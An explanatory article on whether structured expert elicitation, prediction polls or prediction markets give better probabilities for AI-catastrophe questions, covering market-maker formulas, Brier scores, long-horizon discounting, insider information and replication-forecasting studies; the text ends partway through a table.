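# When Structured Expert Elicitation Outperforms Prediction Markets on AI Risk Questions

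## Markets, crowds and expert panels

There are three main ways to get a probability from a group of people. A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. In a prediction poll, many people state probabilities directly on a platform that scores them, and a formula combines their answers. In structured expert elicitation, an analyst questions specialists under a protocol that sets in advance how the questions are asked, whether the experts may confer, and how their answers are combined into one result. People use these methods when past data are scarce, as they are for disasters caused by AI.

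How likely is it that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2035? The closest to a direct answer is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June 2026 that asked about the same event with a deadline of 2050. The median AI expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster (a generalist with a record of high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments) gave 70%, and the median member of the public gave 35%. Experts and superforecasters also gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2035. Multiplying the two answers gives about 31% for the experts and 35% for the superforecasters. These are rough working figures, because the product of two medians need not be the median of the products.

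### How each instrument produces a number

A market on this question would sell a contract that pays $1 if the event happens by the deadline and nothing if it doesn't. Ignoring risk and the long wait for payment, someone who believes the chance is 31% should buy below 31 cents and sell above it. The price settles where buy and sell orders meet, so it is not an average of everyone's opinion, and people who don't trade don't affect it.

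In the older market design, the continuous double auction, traders post offers to each other. If the best offer to buy stands at 28 cents and the best offer to sell at 34, readers usually take the midpoint, 31%, as the probability. The economist Robin Hanson proposed another design for markets with few traders, the logarithmic market scoring rule, in which a program always stands ready to trade and sets its price by a formula. If traders have bought *y* "yes" shares and *n* "no" shares, then

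price of "yes" = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

where *b* is a constant that fixes how far each purchase moves the price. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, describe tournament markets with *b* set at 250. Open such a market on the AI question at 50 cents, and a trader who buys 200 "no" shares brings the price down to 31. With shares that pay $1, that costs about $119. The program guarantees that there is always a price, but in a quiet market the price may be one person's opinion.

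Most real-money markets on AI are about subjects other than disasters. Asterisk (2026) counted dozens of AI markets on the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket, with $25 million in volume on questions about which laboratory will have the top model on a given date. The play-money site Manifold has a market closer to the disaster question, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, which also counts an incident that costs 100 lives. Its rules require a single incident and a "sufficiently advanced" AI model, which excludes ordinary software bugs and losses that add up over several incidents. A second Manifold market asks whether people will blame AI for 1,000 deaths by the end of 2035. Its creator ruled in December 2025 that deaths from a fleet of self-driving cars could add up over the years toward the total, even if the cars were safer than human drivers. A market's price is the probability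 of the event its rules define, and markets with similar titles can define quite different events.

In a prediction poll, nobody trades. One forecaster enters 40% and another 10%, and the simplest formula averages them to 25%. The better polls do more. The Good Judgment Project was a research team in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. By its last season, its formula kept only the more recent forecasts and gave the most accurate forecaster 13 to 16 times the weight of the median one. It then pushed the average away from 50%, a step called extremizing:

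new probability = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

The team set *a* to 1.5 for its ordinary forecasters, which turns 25% into 16% and 70% into 78%. This adjustment is meant to correct an average that is too close to 50% because each forecaster has only part of the evidence and hedges accordingly.

In October 2025, Metaculus, a public prediction poll, had two questions close to the example. The crowd gave an 80% chance of an AI malfunction causing at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032, and a 40% chance of one causing at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage by the same deadline. The survey gave only 31% to an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2035, even though the larger, earlier event would almost surely also count as this one. One person could not coherently give both the 40% and the 31%, but these were different people answering at different times, so their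 figures need not agree.

*Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) calls expert elicitation structured when it treats judgments with the same care as data and leaves them open to the same review. The protocols differ mainly in how much the experts talk and in who or what combines their judgments. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again. *The PHEM-B toolbox of methods for incorporating the influences on Behaviour*, a guide for public health modellers, describes Delphi alongside the Sheffield framework, in which experts judge alone and then discuss their differences until they reach a consensus, and Cooke's method, which weights experts by their scores on questions whose answers the analyst already knows. The IDEA protocol, a modified Delphi, places a discussion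 between two private estimates. Hanea and colleagues call it behavioural aggregation when the group itself must agree on a figure, and mathematical aggregation when a rule produces one.

On the example question, members of a Delphi panel would privately write down probabilities with reasons, read each other's reasons without names attached, and revise. The analyst would then take, say, the median of the last round. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a real panel of this type, in which 272 AI experts went through three rounds in late 2025. They judged that, under business as usual, 18 of 24 risks were more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The 31% figure comes from a less structured survey by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) introduced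 in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* as a group of 339 selected experts who give forecasts every month. Its questions are fixed and the institute reports medians, so it is closer to a repeated survey than to a Delphi.

### Calibration, the Brier score and AUC

A forecasting question resolves when its answer becomes known, and anyone can then score the forecasts. Three measures are common in this literature, and they reward different things.

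Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 80% to each of twenty events, about sixteen should happen. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so a single forecast of 31% can't be well or badly calibrated by itself, whatever happens by 2035.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Many papers, including those from the Good Judgment Project, add the squared differences for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score on a two-way question, so always answering 50% scores 0.5. Scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both use the same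 scale. Hanea and colleagues warn that even on the same scale, scores from different sets of questions don't compare well, because some sets are harder to predict.

AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that didn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a forecaster gave 60% and 30% to two events that happened, and 40% and 10% to two that didn't. Three of the four possible pairs are in the right order (the exception is 30% and 40%), so the AUC is 0.75. Halving all four forecasts leaves the order and the AUC unchanged but worsens the Brier score, on the 0-to-1 scale, from 0.205 to 0.314. A panel can therefore rank risks well while its percentages are far off, which is a serious defect for someone who needs a probability to make a decision.

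### Who answers, how they answer, and how the answers are combined

In comparisons between experts and prediction markets, the two groups usually differ in who takes part, whether they state probabilities or trade, and how the final number is produced. Any of these differences could explain why one group did better.

| Forecast | Who answers | How they answer | What produces the final number |
|---|---|---|---|
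| Manifold market | Anyone who joins | Trading play money | The current price |
| Good Judgment Project elite market | Superforecasters | Trading play money | The current price |
| Good Judgment Project elite poll | Superforecasters | Stating probabilities, in teams | A weighted and extremized average |
| LEAP | AI experts, superforecasters and the public, reported separately | Stating probabilities | The median of each group |

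The three groups' median answers to the same LEAP question ranged from 35% to 70%, which shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. AI models can also serve as respondents. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) presents a dashboard that takes the unweighted median of forecasts from four leading AI models. In September 2026, that median was 6% for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, while LEAP's experts had given 2% on a similar question. In July 2026, an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters match or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but considers it unsettled how far this success carries over to less traditional ones.

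The rule used to combine individual forecasts deserves more attention than it gets. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, published six members' probabilities for an AI catastrophe: 10%, 1%, 40%, 16%, 2% and 35%. The mean is 17.3% and the median is 13%, but the group's published figure is 9.7%. The page describes this as the geometric mean of the probabilities, which would be 8.7%. Converting the probabilities to odds, taking the geometric mean of those, and converting back gives 9.7%. The same six forecasts can therefore produce a combined estimate as low as 8.7% or as high as 17.3%, depending on the rule used.

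The method used to combine forecasts can also change whether markets or polls are more accurate. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) reports an experiment with more than 2,400 people and 261 geopolitical events, in which market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. However, polls of forecasters working in teams beat the same kind of market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better past performance, then recalibrated the result.

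Atanasov and colleagues came closest to separating the effect of who forecasts from the effect of the system they use. In the tournament's fourth season, superforecasters and ordinary forecasters each had their own market and team poll, all on the same 136 questions. On the 0-to-2 Brier scale, the superforecasters scored 0.173 in the market and 0.156 in the poll. The ordinary crowds, though three times as large, scored 0.215 and 0.203. Changing the people cut the error by about 21%, while the gap between market and poll was small enough to be chance. The superforecasters were no better calibrated than the others, and their whole advantage came from better distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Applying these results to AI requires caution because many of the superforecasters picked their own system, the market used play money, and the superforecasters had a proven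 record of forecasting, which is different from expertise in a subject.

That last distinction is why "experts beat markets" and "structured panels beat markets" are separate claims. The first is about people, and credentials are a poor guide to who judges well. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a study in natural resource management, cites work from many fields showing no correlation between good judgment under uncertainty and experience, education or peer recommendation. Self-assessment is no better a guide. In Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, Pavel Atanasov reports that poll participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly did not reliably forecast it better than those who rated theirs modestly.

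The second claim is about procedure, and it could be true even if no experts took part. *Prediction markets* (Healy, 2010) reports laboratory experiments in which a Delphi-style repeated poll did better than a double auction when there were few traders and the information was complex. The experiments compared mechanisms, so they are evidence for the procedure but not for expertise. A trial that set a Delphi panel of AI researchers against a market of hobbyists would test both claims at once. If the panel won, the organisers still wouldn't know whether to recruit more researchers or run the same protocol with good generalists.

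### What makes AI risk questions hard

Few people trade in prediction markets on AI risk questions. Asterisk estimates that about 90% of the volume on Kalshi is sports betting. A story has to be big already before it attracts enough traders to make the price informative.

Some of the best evidence is also secret. The company that built an unreleased model is the first to know what it can do and how close it has come to causing harm in tests, and outsiders may find out late or not at all. This is a problem for every forecasting method, but an analyst assembling a panel can at least try to recruit people with access.

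AI risk questions can also take years to resolve. Half of the Good Judgment Project's questions closed within 82 days. A question asked in mid-2026 about whether a disaster will happen by the end of 2035 would stay open about forty times as long, unless the disaster happened sooner. Meanwhile, traders' money is tied up, and poll forecasters and panellists have no scores to show which of them to trust.

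## Checking whether a market can answer the question

The price of a contract on an AI risk may be worthless as a probability. Before relying on it, a reader should check how much money it takes to move the price, how long traders must wait for payment, whether the people who know most can trade, exactly what outcome the contract pays out on, and whether the winners would have any use for the money. A market can fail on any one of these even if it does well on the rest.

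### Traders and depth

*Building the truth machine*, an analysis of political contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, estimates how much a trader would have to spend to move each contract's price by five cents. It calls a contract "reportable" if this is expensive and "fragile" if it is cheap. Only 1.3% were reportable. The gap between the best offers to buy and to sell was typically more than 20% of the midpoint. For a contract priced at 31 cents, that means a buy offer of about 28 cents and a sell offer of about 34 cents, with no reason in the order book to prefer either price.

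Thinly traded markets can be badly wrong. When Kalshi opened in 2021, it listed weekly questions on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, which drew about $8,000 each. Asterisk reports that one of these markets implied a 3% chance that German cases would pass a threshold, a week before the Omicron variant hit and cases passed it.

The evidence is mixed on whether trading volume shows which prices to trust. *Prediction Markets?* (Clinton and Huang, 2025) examined more than 2,500 political markets on four exchanges in the last five weeks of the 2024 US presidential campaign. On the eve of the election, 93% of the markets on PredictIt did better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket, even though PredictIt capped each trader's stake at $850 per contract. Busier markets were no more accurate after adjusting for the type of event. However, the exchanges listed different contracts,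 and "better than chance" is a low bar that a market would clear by pricing a near-certainty at 60%.

Small markets may also be accurate because their traders copy prices from larger ones. Aktuğ and Torul (2026), in *Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets*, compared nine betting platforms during the same presidential race and traced nearly 85% of price discovery to Polymarket and Betfair. Traders on smaller exchanges could look up those prices. Copying can't be the whole explanation, because Clinton and Huang found different prices for identical contracts on different exchanges. Still, traders in an AI disaster contract will usually have no larger market to copy.

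Other results suggest that busier markets are more accurate. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that Kalshi beat every poll-based forecaster in the 2024 national race, the battleground states and the Senate, and lost to one of them only in the thinly traded House districts. In *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets*, Mancino, Sevim and colleagues (2026) looked at 679 of Polymarket's largest markets a week before they resolved. Prices were more than 25 points from the outcome in 19 (11%) of the 171 markets that attracted the most money, trades and traders, and in 145 (29%) of the other 508. Part of the difference may come from harder questions, because the measure counts a reasonable 60% on a close race as a miss. Asterisk found that higher volume was associated with greater accuracy only in markets that lasted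 90 days or more. Nearly all AI risk questions last at least that long, so low volume should count against markets on these questions more than Clinton and Huang's result would suggest.

The evidence is mixed partly because extra traders can make a market more or less accurate. *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* points out that people who trade without information distort prices, but that informed traders need someone to win money from. If the uninformed traders leave, gathering information is no longer profitable.

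Few traders seem to be informed. In a study of 1.7 million Polymarket accounts and nearly $14 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025, a team at London Business School and Yale found that about 3% of accounts made persistent profits and drove most of the movement in prices toward the outcome. The other accounts supplied most of the volume without improving accuracy, according to team member Gomez-Cram in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*. Some of the 3% may only have been lucky. When the researchers tested the skilled traders on trades that hadn't been used to identify them, 44% stayed skilled (LeCompte, in *Wisdom of a Few?*). The number of traders is therefore a weak check, because two hundred people may be trading an AI contract with no skilled traders among them, and the exchange page won't show it.

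### Paying for depth

A sponsor can pay for depth by funding an automated market maker of the kind Robin Hanson proposed. The program keeps a running total called the cost function,

C = b × ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

where *y* and *n* are the "yes" and "no" shares it has sold so far. A trader pays the difference between C after the trade and C before it. At the start, with no shares sold, C equals b × ln 2. If the event happens, the program pays out *y* dollars, having taken in C − b ln 2. Since C is always larger than *y*, and larger than *n* too, the program can never lose more than b ln 2. For a question with N possible answers the limit is b ln N.

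Suppose a sponsor sets *b* at 20,000 for a yes-or-no question and opens the market at 50 cents. The sponsor can lose at most $13,863. Moving the price from 50 to 55 cents costs a trader about $2,100, whereas with *b* at 250 it costs $26. A trader with good reason to think the chance is 5% could buy about 58,900 "no" shares for $46,050, which would lower the price from 50 cents to 5. If payment comes soon, the trader can expect a profit of about $9,900, which the sponsor in effect pays for the forecast.

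Atanasov and colleagues compared the automated market maker with the continuous double auction in a randomised experiment with over 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, and the market maker was more accurate. Polymarket now subsidises depth in another way, through its *Liquidity Rewards* programme, which pays traders daily for leaving offers open near the midpoint. Users can also add rewards, and The Defiant's *Polymarket Traders Vote on Jesus' Return* reports that one user accidentally put about $70,000 into the market on the Second Coming.

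It is less clear who would pay for markets on AI disasters. Anyone can read the price without helping to fund the market, so private sponsors have little reason to pay. *Building the truth machine* suggests that exchanges could fund these markets with some of their sports revenue, or that charities and government research agencies could pay.

### Years until payout

Take a contract that pays $1 in nine years, roughly the time left on a question about 2035. Suppose the true chance is 5% and safe assets yield 4% a year. A dollar in the safe asset grows to 1.04^9 = $1.42, so a dollar paid in nine years is worth 70.3 cents today.

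value of "yes" today = 0.05 × 70.3 = 3.5 cents

value of "no" today = 0.95 × 70.3 = 66.7 cents

A trader who cares only about expected profit will buy "yes" below 3.5 cents and "no" below 66.7 cents, which is when "yes" trades above 33.3 cents. Between 3.5 and 33.3 cents, neither purchase beats the safe asset. A price of 30 cents is six times the true chance, but a newcomer who knows this would expect to earn less by correcting it than by holding the safe asset. People who already hold "yes" would gladly sell at 30 cents, which lowers the price somewhat, but once they have sold, nobody has a reason to push it lower.

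The subsidy doesn't solve this. In the sponsored market above, the trader who puts the probability at 5% would now stop buying "no" when the price reached 33 cents, because any further shares would earn less than the safe asset.

A few details change the edges of the band. A disaster contract can pay "yes" holders as soon as the disaster happens, which raises the lower edge, though never above 5 cents. A trader who expects others to correct the price soon can buy now and sell to them, but the profit depends on those others actually buying. For a trader whose alternative is shares returning 10% a year, rather than a safe 4%, the band runs from about 2 to 60 cents, ignoring the shares' extra risk.

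Interest on open positions narrows the band. The table assumes that the price doesn't change after the trader buys and that the trader reinvests the interest at 4%. The second row uses 31%, the rough figure that AI experts' answers implied for the 2035 disaster question.

| True chance | Band with no interest | Band with 3.5% interest | Band with 4% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5% to 33% | 4.7% to 9.8% | None |
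| 31% | 22% to 52% | 29% to 34% | None |

Kalshi pays 3.5% interest on both cash and open positions. The rate is variable (it was 4.05% at launch), and only users in the United States with an average balance of at least $250 qualify. A long-dated AI contract on Kalshi therefore has a fairly narrow band as long as the exchange keeps its rate close to what safe assets pay. In March 2026, Polymarket paid 4%, but only on thirteen listed political events, none of them about AI, so a long-dated AI contract there has the full band unless the exchange has since added AI events to the list.

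Real market prices include a discount for waiting. For months in 2025, "no" shares in Polymarket's market on whether Jesus Christ would return that year sold for about 96 cents. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, interpret this price as offering a return of about 4.2% for locking money up for most of a year, rather than as implying a 4% chance of the Second Coming. They estimated the yearly return that traders seemed to demand for waiting, using Polymarket contracts that had stayed above 90 cents for at least a week and hadn't sharply reversed. The average was between 3% and 7%, depending on the estimation method. Near-certain contracts tend to look more underpriced the further they are from settlement, and correcting prices for this return removed 48% to 88% of that tendency.

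The correction improved overall accuracy much less. For contracts more than 180 days from settlement, Gebele and Matthes report a Brier score of 0.1070 before the correction and 0.1063 after it, compared with 0.032 for contracts in their last 30 days. Most of the long-range error came from uncertainty about the future, which interest payments can't reduce.

How far prices stray within the band has to be measured separately from its width. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) summarises an older study by Page and Clemen of 1,787 markets on the exchange Intrade. With more than 100 days to go, prices of 20 and 80 cents were off by 4.7 to 10.9 points. Contracts on unlikely events were too expensive, and those on likely events were too cheap. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds the same pattern at long range in every subject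 area it covers.

Maresca then ran 400 simulated markets, each with ten AI traders. All the traders had noisy but good evidence about an event whose true chance was 5% or 95%, and which resolved in either four days or two years. The longer wait added only 0.72 points of error, where theory predicted about 6. Paying traders interest at the safe rate removed about 83% of the effect and raised the share of their wealth that they put into the market from 17% to 62%. These results offer some reassurance that a wide band needn't produce a wildly wrong price. But Maresca had dropped the cautious traders after a pilot in which they hardly traded, and every remaining trader started with useful evidence. In a real AI disaster market, some traders may be too cautious to trade much, and some may lack useful evidence.

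### Who has the information

Markets have one advantage over panels when the relevant information is secret. A panel's organiser has to work out who knows something and persuade them to take part. *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* (2022) notes that a market's operator doesn't need to know who is informed. The chance of profit attracts informed people, and they can stay anonymous.

A market can sometimes clearly answer a question because some of its traders have inside information. Scott Alexander's *Mantic Monday* (2026), a column on prediction markets, describes a trader who made $1 million by getting 22 of 23 questions right about the year's top Google searches. Alexander concludes that this must have been a Google insider. Another trader raised the chance of María Corina Machado winning the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize from 4% to 73% twelve hours before the announcement, perhaps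 after finding a draft on the prize's website. Somebody also bet about $32,000 that Venezuela's president would be captured, just before the secret operation that did so. Alexander thinks insider trading is bad for other traders but good for everyone who only wants to read an accurate price.

One objection to this is that ordinary traders and market makers who expect to lose to insiders will demand wider spreads or leave, and if they leave, the insiders have no one to trade with. A market can survive a few leaks about search rankings, but it would have trouble if people at one company had most of the relevant knowledge.

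In the known cases, the secret was also about to come out, which is not true of AI disaster questions. An employee who knows when a laboratory will release a model is in much the same position as the Google trader, and can profit quickly from contracts on which company will have the top model on a given date. Another employee might see an unreleased model get past its safeguards in a test and conclude that the chance of a major AI disaster by 2035 is 40%, when the market is at 31%. Without interest on the position, a 40% chance of a dollar in nine years is worth 28 cents today. Even if the estimate is right, the employee has no reason to buy at 31 cents unless the test results are likely to leak and move the price soon.

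The size of the reward also affects whether informed people trade. The sponsor in the earlier example can lose at most $13,863, so all informed traders together can win no more than that from the market maker. A laboratory employee who trades on confidential test results could lose their job or be prosecuted. Where trading bans and confidentiality agreements work, they keep out the people whose knowledge the price lacks. If the bans work only partly, a reader can't tell whether a steady price means that insiders see no danger or that they aren't trading.

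Panels have this problem too, since the same agreement stops an employee from telling a panel what the tests found. But a panel's organiser can ask the company for permission, agree on what the report will leave out, and record who had access to what, none of which is possible with anonymous traders.

Even when secrecy isn't a barrier, the specialists who know most may not trade. After an outbreak of hantavirus on a cruise ship in May 2026, Polymarket's price for the World Health Organization declaring a pandemic reached 19%, then fell to 5%, with about $14 million traded. In Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*, one infectious-disease researcher calls the chance of a global outbreak "very, very low", and the epidemiologist Bill Hanage suggests that such bets partly measure how the public feels.

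### What the contract pays on

Someone has to decide whether the event happened. At Kalshi a staff member decides, while at Polymarket holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote, and the losing voters forfeit their stakes to the winners. Neither system can make up for a vague rule. Traders bet over $100 million on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit, then disagreed about whether a particular jacket counted as one. When US forces captured Venezuela's president in January 2026, Polymarket ruled that this was not an "invasion", because its definition required an intention to control territory.

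A clear resolution rule can still depend on an unreliable source. One Polymarket contract on whether a Ukrainian town would fall relied on maps from the Institute for the Study of War. According to *Mantic Monday*, a few hours before the deadline the map showed a Russian advance that hadn't happened. Polymarket paid out based on the map, the advance then disappeared from it, and the institute fired a staff member.

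Bad rulings distort market prices most when the true probability is small. Suppose an AI catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening by the deadline, and traders see a 3% chance that the exchange will wrongly announce one if none happens. The fair price is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.03, or about 4%, and three quarters of that comes from the risk of a wrong ruling. If the true chance were 50%, the same 3% risk would raise the price by only 1.5 percentage points.

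AI contracts are especially prone to disputes over how they should resolve because they usually depend on whether AI caused an event. If a hospital's software recommends a fatal dose and a tired doctor approves it, or a power grid fails while an AI system is helping to run it, two careful judges could disagree about whether AI was to blame. A reader can test the contract's resolution rule on a few such cases and, if the answers aren't obvious, treat the market as a bet on how the judge will rule.

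### Whether the payout is worth having

The price of a contract on human extinction carries no information about the probability of extinction. Nobody would be alive to collect on "yes", so a "yes" share is worth nothing whether the probability is 1% or 90%. A "no" share pays $1 in every future in which its buyer is alive to use the money. The buyer can ignore the other futures, because the safe asset would be worthless in them too, so over nine years at 4% a year the "no" share is worth 70.3 cents. The no-trade band for the "yes" price therefore runs from 0 to 29.7 cents, whatever the probability of extinction. Someone might still buy "yes" in the hope of reselling it to a more frightened person, but the price would then reflect traders' fear.

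Disasters that leave survivors bend the price instead of breaking it. Let *p* be the probability and *m* the value of a dollar after the disaster compared with its value otherwise. Leaving the delay aside, a fair price is

price = p × m / (p × m + 1 − p)

Suppose the probability of a disaster, *p*, is 5%. If the disaster leaves money worth a tenth as much, perhaps because banks have failed or there is little to buy, the price falls to 0.5%. If survivors are poor but shops and courts still work, a dollar may be worth three times as much to them, and the price rises to 13.6%. Nobody knows this multiplier, *m*, so nobody can recover *p* from the price. An event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage would leave the value of a dollar nearly unchanged, so the 2035 question passes this check easily, but a question about a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity probably doesn't.

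Two people can still bet on extinction privately if the optimist pays the pessimist now and the pessimist repays a larger sum later if the world is still there. This is a loan, so its terms depend on how much the optimist trusts the pessimist to repay, as well as on what each believes about extinction. An exchange can also list contracts on earlier warning signs, such as a first serious incident, but someone then has to estimate how likely extinction is given the warning.

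### The argument from democratic decline

*Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the strongest claim for experts over markets on slow, long-run questions. It follows nine forecasts about American democracy from October 2025 to March 2026, on subjects such as a third term for President Trump or a civil war. The median forecast moved by 3 points. According to the post, ratings from Bright Line Watch, a project that asks political scientists to score American democracy from 0 to 100, fell by 14 points over the same period. The post attributes the gap to the cost of locking up money, low liquidity and confusing rules, and advises readers to start from expert opinion.

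The comparison is much weaker than it looks. According to the post, the experts' rating fell from 67 to 53 between November 2024 and April 2025, before the nine forecasts begin. The rating and the forecasts also measure different things, as a commenter objects. A political scientist can lower a rating of how democratic the country is now without thinking a civil war is more likely. The forecast closest to the experts' subject, a Manifold market on whether the United States would still be a liberal democracy at the end of Trump's term, fell from 69% to 40%, but the post sets it aside as an outlier.

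The explanation that delay distorts prices doesn't fit the nine forecasts either. Only one, on Trump winning the 2028 election, comes from a real-money market, and Polymarket pays 4% interest on contracts about that election. Three are from Metaculus, where forecasters stake no money, and five use Manifold's play money. Delay also pushes low prices up, toward 50%, so if it had distorted a 3% forecast of civil war, the true chance would be below 3%.

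Another assumption is that the experts are right, which Bright Line Watch's ratings can't establish because they never resolve. When the experts forecast a rating of 48 for 2027, they are predicting what they and their colleagues will say, and a correct prediction would show only that they know their own profession. Democrats outnumber Republicans among the experts by 8.5 to 1. The post replies that ratings also varied under President Biden and that the questions concern procedures rather than policies. This fairly answers the charge of crude partisanship, but the ratings are still not a record of what happened. When an index like this disagrees with a market price, finding out which is wrong requires an event that both sides agreed in advance would settle the question.

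## What direct comparisons have found

SCORE, a research programme on the reliability of social science, comes closest to such a test. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded it from 2019, partly to learn how well people can predict whether a published finding will hold up when someone repeats the study with new data. One team ran a prediction market on 3,000 papers, another asked structured panels to assess the same papers, and independent researchers replicated a small sample.

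### A market and a panel on the same studies

Replication Markets, the team that ran the market, recruited openly. In *You are invited to join Replication Markets*, Dreber (2019) asked scholars, their students and anyone else interested to take part. Most of the people who made the team's first forecasts were early- or mid-career academics, according to Social Science Space's *Using prediction markets to forecast replication across fields* (2020). Each of the ten rounds covered about 300 papers, with one week of surveys and two weeks of trading, so traders had little time for any one paper. One trader, who finished first in six of the ten market rounds, reported spending about two and a half minutes on each paper.

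The other team, repliCATS, had panels assess the claims using the IDEA protocol. Its dataset, *repliCATS-SCORE*, contains group scores from 38 formulas for combining the panellists' estimates.

*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) scored both teams on 37 completed replications.

| | Replication Markets | repliCATS |
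|---|---|---|
| Median AUC (range) | 0.76 (0.72 to 0.82) | 0.76 (0.68 to 0.81) |
| Median share of papers classified correctly (range) | 73% (68% to 76%) | 68% (59% to 78%) |

The 73% and 68% correspond to 27 and 25 correct predictions out of 37, a difference too small to justify preferring either method. The true success rate could be about 57% to 85% for the first and 51% to 80% for the second. The measured AUC of 0.76 is just as uncertain. If about half of the 37 papers replicated, as in SCORE's replications overall, the true AUC could be between roughly 0.60 and 0.92.

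A sample of this size is large enough to show that both teams probably did better than chance, but too small to detect a modest difference between them. If the two methods disagreed about one paper in five and one was 5 percentage points more accurate, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 600 replications.

The top of each range needs more caution than the median. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) reports success rates of 76% for repliCATS and 78% for Replication Markets, each on its best-performing measure, but the preprint gives these two figures the other way round. Either way, picking the best of several scores after seeing the answers makes a method look more accurate than it is, especially when a team has 38 formulas to pick from.

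Both teams relied largely on academics, so this comparison tests procedure more than expertise, and the two procedures did equally well. It also provides little evidence about questions that take a long time to resolve or depend on secret information. A replication's outcome depends on whether the effect is real, which is already settled when people make their forecasts, and everyone could read the same paper.

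SCORE's researchers ran a second contest on 100 claims from early COVID-19 preprints and later tested 29 of them in replications with large enough samples. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) reports on two sets of IDEA panels, one of 98 more experienced people, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers, and one of 88 undergraduates at a US university. A separate team ran the market. Since 19 of the 29 claims replicated, someone who always predicted success would have been right 66% of the time.

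| Forecast | Claims classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Opening market price, calculated from the original study's p-value | 76% |
| Average answer in the market team's survey | 72% |
| Final market price | 69% |
| Undergraduate panels after discussion | 66% |
| Always "it will replicate" | 66% |
| Experienced panels after discussion | 64% |

The final market price was also slightly ahead of both sets of panels on average error and on correlation with the outcomes, but with 29 claims these gaps could easily be chance. Neither method clearly beat giving the same answer for every claim, which is more worrying. The human effort did not obviously help either. A formula set the market's opening price for each claim from one number in the paper, and after about two weeks of trading the market had two fewer correct answers. Discussion lowered the experienced panels' score from 69% to 64%, although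 it raised the undergraduates' from 59%. Across all 100 claims, the experienced panels' forecasts had a correlation of 0.68 with the final market prices, so the two groups were probably relying on many of the same clues.

Markets have done better on other sets of studies. In four earlier projects covering 103 published results, they classified 73% correctly. But on 22 tests of whether established theories applied in a new setting, markets and surveys both classified only 50% correctly. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) compared a market with an ordinary survey. The correlation with the outcomes was 0.43 for the market and 0.26 for the survey. The average forecast of the replication rate was 70% in the market and 65% in the survey, but the true rate was 57%. The market may have ranked the studies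 a little better while being more overoptimistic, but 28 studies are too few to establish either.

### Markets and polls in geopolitical tournaments

Geopolitical tournaments offer larger samples, though the people polled are mostly educated volunteers rather than specialists. In the Good Judgment Project's randomised experiment, team polls beat a market. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* reports that the analysis left out the superforecasters, so exceptional people don't explain the win. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* found that the polls' advantage was biggest at the start of long-running questions. That is encouraging for polling on AI risk, although the long questions in this tournament lasted months.

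When Atanasov and colleagues compared markets and team polls in the next season, the polls' lead had shrunk to 0.015 on the 0-to-2 Brier scale, with a margin of error running from a 0.035 lead for the polls to a 0.005 lead for the markets. The gap probably shrank partly because the earlier market was a double auction, while the later ones used an automated market maker, which the same researchers found to be more accurate. Claims that panels or polls beat markets may therefore be true only of badly designed markets.

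In the same data, the choice of forecasters mattered more than the formula used to combine their answers. A simple average of the superforecasters' answers had a 15% lower (better) Brier score than the full formula achieved with a larger group of ordinary forecasters.

### Separating the formula from the format

These comparisons change two things at once, since one group trades while another states probabilities, and only the stated probabilities go through a formula. In the tournament's third season, the Good Judgment Project found a way to separate these differences by assigning 535 volunteers at random to a market and requiring each to state a probability before placing an order. The same people, looking at the same prices at the same moment, therefore produced both a market price and a poll on 113 questions.

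| Forecast from the same traders | Brier score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
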